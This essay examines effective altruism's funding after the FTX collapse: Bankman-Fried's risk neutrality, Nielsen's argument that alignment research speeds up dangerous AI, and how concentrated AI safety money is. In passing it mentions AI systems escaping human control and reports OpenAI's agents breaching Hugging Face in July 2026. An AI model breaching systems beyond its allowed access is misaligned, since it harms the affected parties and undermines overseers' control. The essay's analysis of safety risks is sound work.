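Bankman-Fried was answering a hypothetical, and he had first asked whether the two Earths would be fully separate and how anyone could know the odds. A philosophy student might give the same answer and never gamble with anyone's money. Aaronson, in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience*, still thinks this attitude to risk probably helped create the conditions for the collapse. If he could have advised Bankman-Fried as a student, he would have urged him to value money logarithmically, so that each doubling of a fortune counts the same and losing everything is infinitely bad. On an even-money bet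 with a 51% chance of winning, someone who follows this rule stakes 2% of their money each time, while someone who is risk-neutral about money stakes all of it.

Bankman-Fried's risk neutrality reflected a wider view in EA. On Clearer Thinking, Cotra called expected value maximization core to EA, by which she meant avoiding any risk aversion beyond what maximizing impact itself requires. That qualification matters a great deal, because if the second billion dollars does less good than the first, a donor who is risk-neutral about the good they do should still be careful with the money. They should also count the harm a failure would do to customers and to every other charity associated with them. By that standard, gambling with the deposits was wrong on utilitarian grounds as well as criminal.

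### Philosophy or ordinary misconduct

MacAskill, who had been an unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund, responded within days. If there had been fraud, he wrote, those involved had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He said the community had emphasized honesty and common-sense moral limits for years, and cited earlier warnings, including "EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous", an essay by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky. But he also admitted that he had probably been wrong to think worries about people misusing EA's ideas were speculative.

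Moskovitz, EA's largest donor, was less inclined to separate EA's ideas from Bankman-Fried's conduct. Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) quotes him as writing that EA had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behavior or given him a convenient rationalization for it, and that "either is bad."

Philosophers debated the case in *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy*, on the philosophy website Daily Nous. The site's editor, Justin Weinberg, granted that EA can in principle include firm limits on how people may do good. But he thought that in practice it was close to utilitarianism, usually a crude version, so nobody should be surprised when its followers depart from common-sense morality. However, he saw no sign that FTX had failed because someone was cheating to maximize utility. Eric Schliesser's complaint resembles Nielsen's about EA judo. He argued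 that when utilitarian projects go wrong, utilitarians blame misguided practitioners or false beliefs and never ask whether their way of thinking is the cause.

The dispute depends partly on whether Bankman-Fried believed what he said. Shortly after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front, and he said yes. Many people took this as a confession that he had never cared about EA, which seemed to clear EA's ideas of blame. The philosopher Eden Lin pointed out that Piper had just reminded him of an earlier conversation, in which he had said that people shouldn't do unethical things for the greater good. On Lin's reading, that claim was the front, and Bankman-Fried may have been a sincere utilitarian. If Lin is right, the remark makes EA's ideas look worse.

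Aaronson also believed Bankman-Fried was sincere. He had gone into finance after MacAskill persuaded him in 2013 to earn money in order to give it away, and had donated since his first trading job. Even as a billionaire, he often slept on a beanbag in the office. Several of Aaronson's readers were unconvinced. One saw plain greed and ambition, with EA as an afterthought, and suggested that con men who used to wear expensive suits now wear hoodies.

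MacAskill later leaned toward a third explanation, that white-collar crime comes more from negligence and self-deception than from deliberate calculation. He doubted that utilitarian reasoning had produced the fraud, because the harm to customers and to EA made it such an obviously bad bet. He concluded that organizations need better governance. One reader replied that the philosophy could have contributed to the crime without recommending it. The reader argued that it gave Bankman-Fried enormous ambitions and a reason to take more risk than most people would, and that it led others to trust him.

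I find that reply more convincing than either extreme. Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk counts somewhat against the principle of maximizing, because he openly derived it from utilitarianism. Taking the deposits doesn't count against the principle, since a competent utilitarian had good reasons to refuse. It is also hard to blame moral certainty in particular. Another participant in the discussion, who was highly confident in something close to utilitarianism, argued that Bankman-Fried's real fault was overconfidence about facts, such as his ability to manage risk without proper accountants. But a person who is sure the cause is good has less reason to check such facts, so Nielsen's everyday warning still applies.

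### A second funder, and who could question him

Cotra proposed more funders as the remedy for centralization. Bankman-Fried was the clearest example of such a funder, and within three months of the podcast his money was gone. 80,000 Hours' *Sam Bankman-Fried high risk approach to crypto* had introduced him as the biggest single source of funding committed to EA and to longtermist projects, which aim to benefit the distant future. On 17 November the organization added a notice to the interview saying it no longer endorsed him as a positive example.

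One failure doesn't show that having more funders is a bad idea, since an organization with twenty donors can survive losing one more easily than an organization with two, which may lose half its income. The episode does show that a second funder can add less independence than it seems to. Bankman-Fried had learned about earning to give from MacAskill, who then advised his fund. The Intrinsic Perspective's *FTX* goes further, describing the company as "essentially made in a lab" to produce donations.

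The collapse also supports the charge about power with some of the evidence that Nielsen left out. Tara Mac Aulay, who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, co-founded Alameda with Bankman-Fried and left in early 2018, as did many others. According to her husband, they left at least partly because of concerns about Bankman-Fried's business ethics. Readers of MacAskill's statement asked why he had remained so close to Bankman-Fried afterward. Others replied that professional investors, who stood to lose billions, had not seen the fraud coming either. That is a fair defense against the accusation that EA's leaders should have detected a secret crime, but a weaker defense of how they treated the earlier concerns, because some of the people who raised them came from EA's own institutions and the movement had come to depend on Bankman-Fried.

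## What the worries imply for EA funding of AI safety

Nielsen wrote little about AI in his 2022 notes. He was broadly positive about work on existential risks, threats that could wipe out humanity or ruin its future, but he had a low opinion of most AI safety work. On the podcast he used AI safety mainly as his example of a fashionable cause. Over the next three years he developed a more specific criticism, that research meant to make AI safe can bring dangerous AI sooner. He aimed it at researchers and AI companies, but it also matters for EA donors, who fund much of this research.

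### Why alignment work could speed up dangerous AI

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) considers practical alignment work on real products. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a chatbot toward answers that people rate highly. Nielsen contrasts the results with Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that users could easily get to do terrible things. He argues that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, AI would still be getting minor mentions on the inside pages of newspapers.

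A well-behaved chatbot attracts more customers, and other companies can build products on it. Investors expect larger profits, and governments have fewer reasons to object. The extra money helps companies build more powerful models sooner. Nielsen compares alignment to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb explodes. Nobody would build bombs that went off at random, so the mechanism that protects a bomb's owner also makes the nuclear threat possible.

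He adds that the safety doesn't last. AI systems consist mostly of ideas that can spread, so once one company has built an aligned system, a government or criminal group with a different notion of safety can use the same ideas to build another. Removing a model's safeguards is also far easier than creating them. If he is right, alignment work speeds up the development of powerful AI everywhere, including by owners who don't want their systems restrained.

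In 2023 Nielsen said he was torn about practical alignment work, and he didn't conclude that researchers should stop doing it. The work may hasten a disaster, but people learn faster from real systems than from abstract argument, so researchers who refuse to do it may give up the best chance of learning to build safe systems.

By 2025 Nielsen had mostly decided against it. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that people have concentrated on the wrong danger. Most of them worry that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, will escape human control. Nielsen thinks this could happen, but he considers the power that ASI would give to whoever or whatever uses it more fundamental. Nobody knows whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could kill most of humanity, such as an engineered virus. If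 there is, someone could use ASI to find it, even if the AI always obeyed its user.

Nielsen also notes that companies pay for alignment because badly behaved products lose customers. He calls this market-supplied safety. Companies have much less reason to pay for better public institutions or for keeping dangerous technologies from spreading. He therefore advises people to work on governance, defenses, or slowing AI down, and to ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. In a postscript of June 2025, he wrote that he feared many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, and that he had never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

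### What follows for a dominant funder

Nielsen doesn't apply this argument to EA's donors. In 2023 he remarked that people wrongly treat safety and capabilities research as separate, and that this sometimes leads to bad funding decisions, but he named no funder. The following inference is not his. If he is right, a dominant funder of alignment research could be repeating one mistake across many grants. Such a funder also pays for the training programs and research groups that draw other people to the same problem, which would compound the mistake. The funder might not notice, because its grantees could meet all their goals while the overall danger grew.

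Whether alignment work does more harm than good depends on how much it reduces the risk of losing control of AI and how much it raises the risk that people use AI to cause a catastrophe. Nielsen doesn't estimate either amount. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance of losing control and, if that doesn't happen, a 20% chance of a deliberate catastrophe. The chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Suppose alignment research then halves the chance of losing control to 5%, but also brings powerful AI forward and leaves institutions less time to prepare. If the chance of a deliberate catastrophe rises to 23%, the research still helps, because 0.95 × 0.77 is about 73%. If it rises to 26%, the research does harm, because 0.95 × 0.74 is about 70%. Someone can therefore accept every step of Nielsen's argument and still favor alignment research if they think it speeds AI up only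 a little or prevents a large enough risk.

Charitable grants may do little to accelerate AI, because they are tiny compared with commercial investment. Anthropic raised about $100 billion when it listed on the stock market in autumn 2026, according to *OpenAI's doom loop* (Blakeley, 2026). A safety grant of $36 million is less than a two-thousandth of that. But an idea can have a large effect even if the grant behind it is small. Nielsen points out that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of AI safety, began developing RLHF in the mid-2010s, and that it later helped make ChatGPT a success and set off the race to build ASI.

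Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's at the Astera Institute, raised a different objection, that if a single ASI comes to dominate the world, a great deal depends on whether it is aligned. Nielsen answers that alignment is one part of making ASI safe and that the market will always supply plenty of it. This answer is less convincing for the failure Byrnes has in mind, because customers notice a rude chatbot but can't tell how a system would behave once it was powerful enough to ignore them. A company competing for those customers may therefore spend too little on finding out.

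That gap in the market supports the best defense of EA's funding. Safety from catastrophe is a public good, and Nielsen himself says EA supplies public goods better than many institutions do. But his later distinction limits this defense. A technique that makes a chatbot more pleasant mostly benefits the company selling it, whatever the inventor intended, so the defense covers a grant only if companies wouldn't have paid for the work themselves.

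By that standard, Coefficient's published plans look fairly good. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for proposals in technical AI safety, covered 21 research areas, so even the technical grants did not all back one approach. Open Philanthropy also invited proposals for work on AI governance, which is close to what Nielsen recommends. More recently, as Coefficient Giving, the organization published *Project Tailwind*, which calls for founders to take on critical problems "that no one owns", and the market probably isn't solving those.

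The funder still decides which problems those are. In the 2025 call, staff put a star beside their favorite topics and a dagger beside those where they would set a high bar. Publishing the list lets outsiders challenge it, but it also shows applicants what to propose and gives anyone with a different project a reason to drop it.

Nielsen's test is hard to apply even to a single grant. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient helped start Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and still funds it. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) puts the grant behind Redwood at $36 million. When OpenAI's agents breached the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood was one of two organizations that OpenAI brought in to investigate. The money built expertise outside the AI companies, as Nielsen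 recommends. But OpenAI chose its investigators, and a credible investigation makes its products easier to trust. Nielsen noted in 2025 that outside evaluators get limited access to models and want to stay on good terms with the companies that make them.

### How concentrated the money is

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says that Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety, and discloses that Coefficient is also 80,000 Hours' main funder. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. According to BusinessDay's *The money is changing. Africa's institutions should be ready for it*, he expects the total to grow by half in each of the next two years, which would bring it to about $2.25 billion in 2027. These figures cover everything Coefficient supports, including malaria nets, so only part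 of the money is for AI.

The whole field of AI safety receives less than that. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the field, and expects the total to pass $1 billion soon. If 60 people allocated $1 billion, each would allocate nearly $17 million on average. A field with so few decision-makers is centralized even if they work for different donors.

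Other funders give much less than Coefficient. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longterm Wiki's *Seldon Lab* puts the fund's total giving since 2019 at $141 million, a rough figure from a machine-generated reference site. If it is about right, Redwood's one grant equals a quarter of everything the fund has given. Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures planned to give about $10 million through Astralis's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that closed in October 2026. Governments are also spending more, through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

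Far larger sums may come from the AI companies' own shares. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Many of its founders and staff have close ties to EA, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Olson expects the two companies' stock market listings to create the world's largest charitable organizations (*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, 2026). Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

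Only part of this money will go to AI safety, and some of it may never arrive. As one participant in an EA Forum discussion pointed out, the founders' pledges are not legally binding. Berger's projection also assumes that both companies go public, and so far only Anthropic has. According to Blakeley, OpenAI tried to go public in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, failed, and is now seeking private funding at $1.25 trillion. For a foundation that owns a quarter of the company, the difference is over $60 billion on paper, about 60 times what Coefficient directed in 2025.

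### More donors, but the same adviser and the same industry

Cotra's remedy for centralization was more funders, and the new fortunes should supply them. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* cites an estimate that the new money could support 100 organizations the size of GiveWell, and warns that it will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it. But the new donors will need advice. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Coefficient offers free advice to people who want to donate large amounts, so many of them may follow the same staff's advice.

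In a piece for Stanford PACS, a university center that studies philanthropy, Tuna reports that Coefficient directed over $200 million from donors other than herself and Moskovitz in 2025. That is about a fifth of its total. This money makes Coefficient less dependent on one couple, but it also extends Coefficient's influence over other people's giving. It has probably done little to diversify AI safety funding so far, because the outside money that The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes went mostly to global health.

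Donors can also share expertise through Lightcone Commons, a platform for coordinating donors. They can rely on the same evaluators and split the cost of a grant, but each keeps control of its own money and can leave at any time. This makes it easier for a small donor to act without joining a large one, although judgment would become concentrated again if everyone followed the same few evaluators.

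Donors who use different advisers can still depend on the same industry for their wealth. Chen (2026) starts *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* by asking how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like the companies' staff and the OpenAI Foundation, have much of their wealth tied up in AI. Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety.

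Suppose a field has four equal donors, and each has a 10% chance of losing their fortune. The chance that the field loses all four is 1 in 10,000 if the losses are independent, but 1 in 10 if all four fortunes depend on the price of the same AI shares. The average loss is the same either way, but in the second case a crash would leave grantees with no other donor to turn to, which is what having more funders was supposed to prevent.

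Some malaria funding now also depends partly on the value of AI companies. In October 2026 Coefficient pledged future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that buys bed nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The charity gains if those investments do well, but the pledge will buy fewer nets if AI companies lose value.

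Another of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth far less if AI had stalled. On this view, donors who hold AI shares will be richest when AI is advancing fastest and the need is greatest, which also makes sense of Tallinn's policy. The argument fails if share prices fall for a reason other than AI stalling. Chen's example is a government shutting Anthropic down in favor of a rival. AI would then be as dangerous as before, but much of the money for making it safer would be gone.

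### Conflicts of interest

If AI shares keep rising, the funding is secure, but the donors have more reason to want the companies to succeed. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their value. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that EA has grown too close to the companies and that humanists should take the lead instead. This is a more specific version of Nielsen's charge about power. Nielsen wrote in 2025 that capital aligns people's beliefs with corporate interests. But he rejected the idea that self-interest explains most disagreement about AI risk, since many people who worry about it have given up fortunes.

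The evidence of actual bias is thin. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), works at Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his role had directly influenced Coefficient's grants, but also no mechanism to prevent it from doing so. SaferAI rates twelve AI companies on their safety practices and consistently puts Anthropic first. Its main funder, Tallinn, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Yet SaferAI has cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5. It also publishes its method, so outsiders can check the ratings, though not whether a harsher evaluator applied for funding and didn't get it.

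This kind of bias doesn't require dishonesty. One writer on the EA Forum argued that Anthropic's staff share friends, advisers, information and a financial stake, so their donations will tend to favor similar groups. A reader objected that some staff criticize the company's safety policies, and that employees of drug companies often donate to critics of the drug industry. The writer replied that the argument requires only that staff agree enough to shape the field. As the staff begin to donate, we will be able to see from their grants who was right.

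Coefficient's staff, not Tuna and Moskovitz, choose most of the grants. This makes casual favoritism less likely, but it protects less when a grant would seriously threaten the donors' interests, because the couple help govern Coefficient. Publishing the reasons for grants also helps, though much less for grants a funder refuses than for those it makes.

Spending early deals with the problem more directly, because donors who have given everything away have no shares to protect. Tuna says that she and Moskovitz are approaching the rate at which they would spend down their fortune. Newer donors may find this hard. 80,000 Hours warns that a shortage of grantmakers could delay much of the new money for years. But once these donors are free to sell their AI shares, they can put the money into something else until they are ready to give it. They would miss any further gains in the shares, and a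 donor who believes AI is about to transform the world may see that as a lot to give up for independence.
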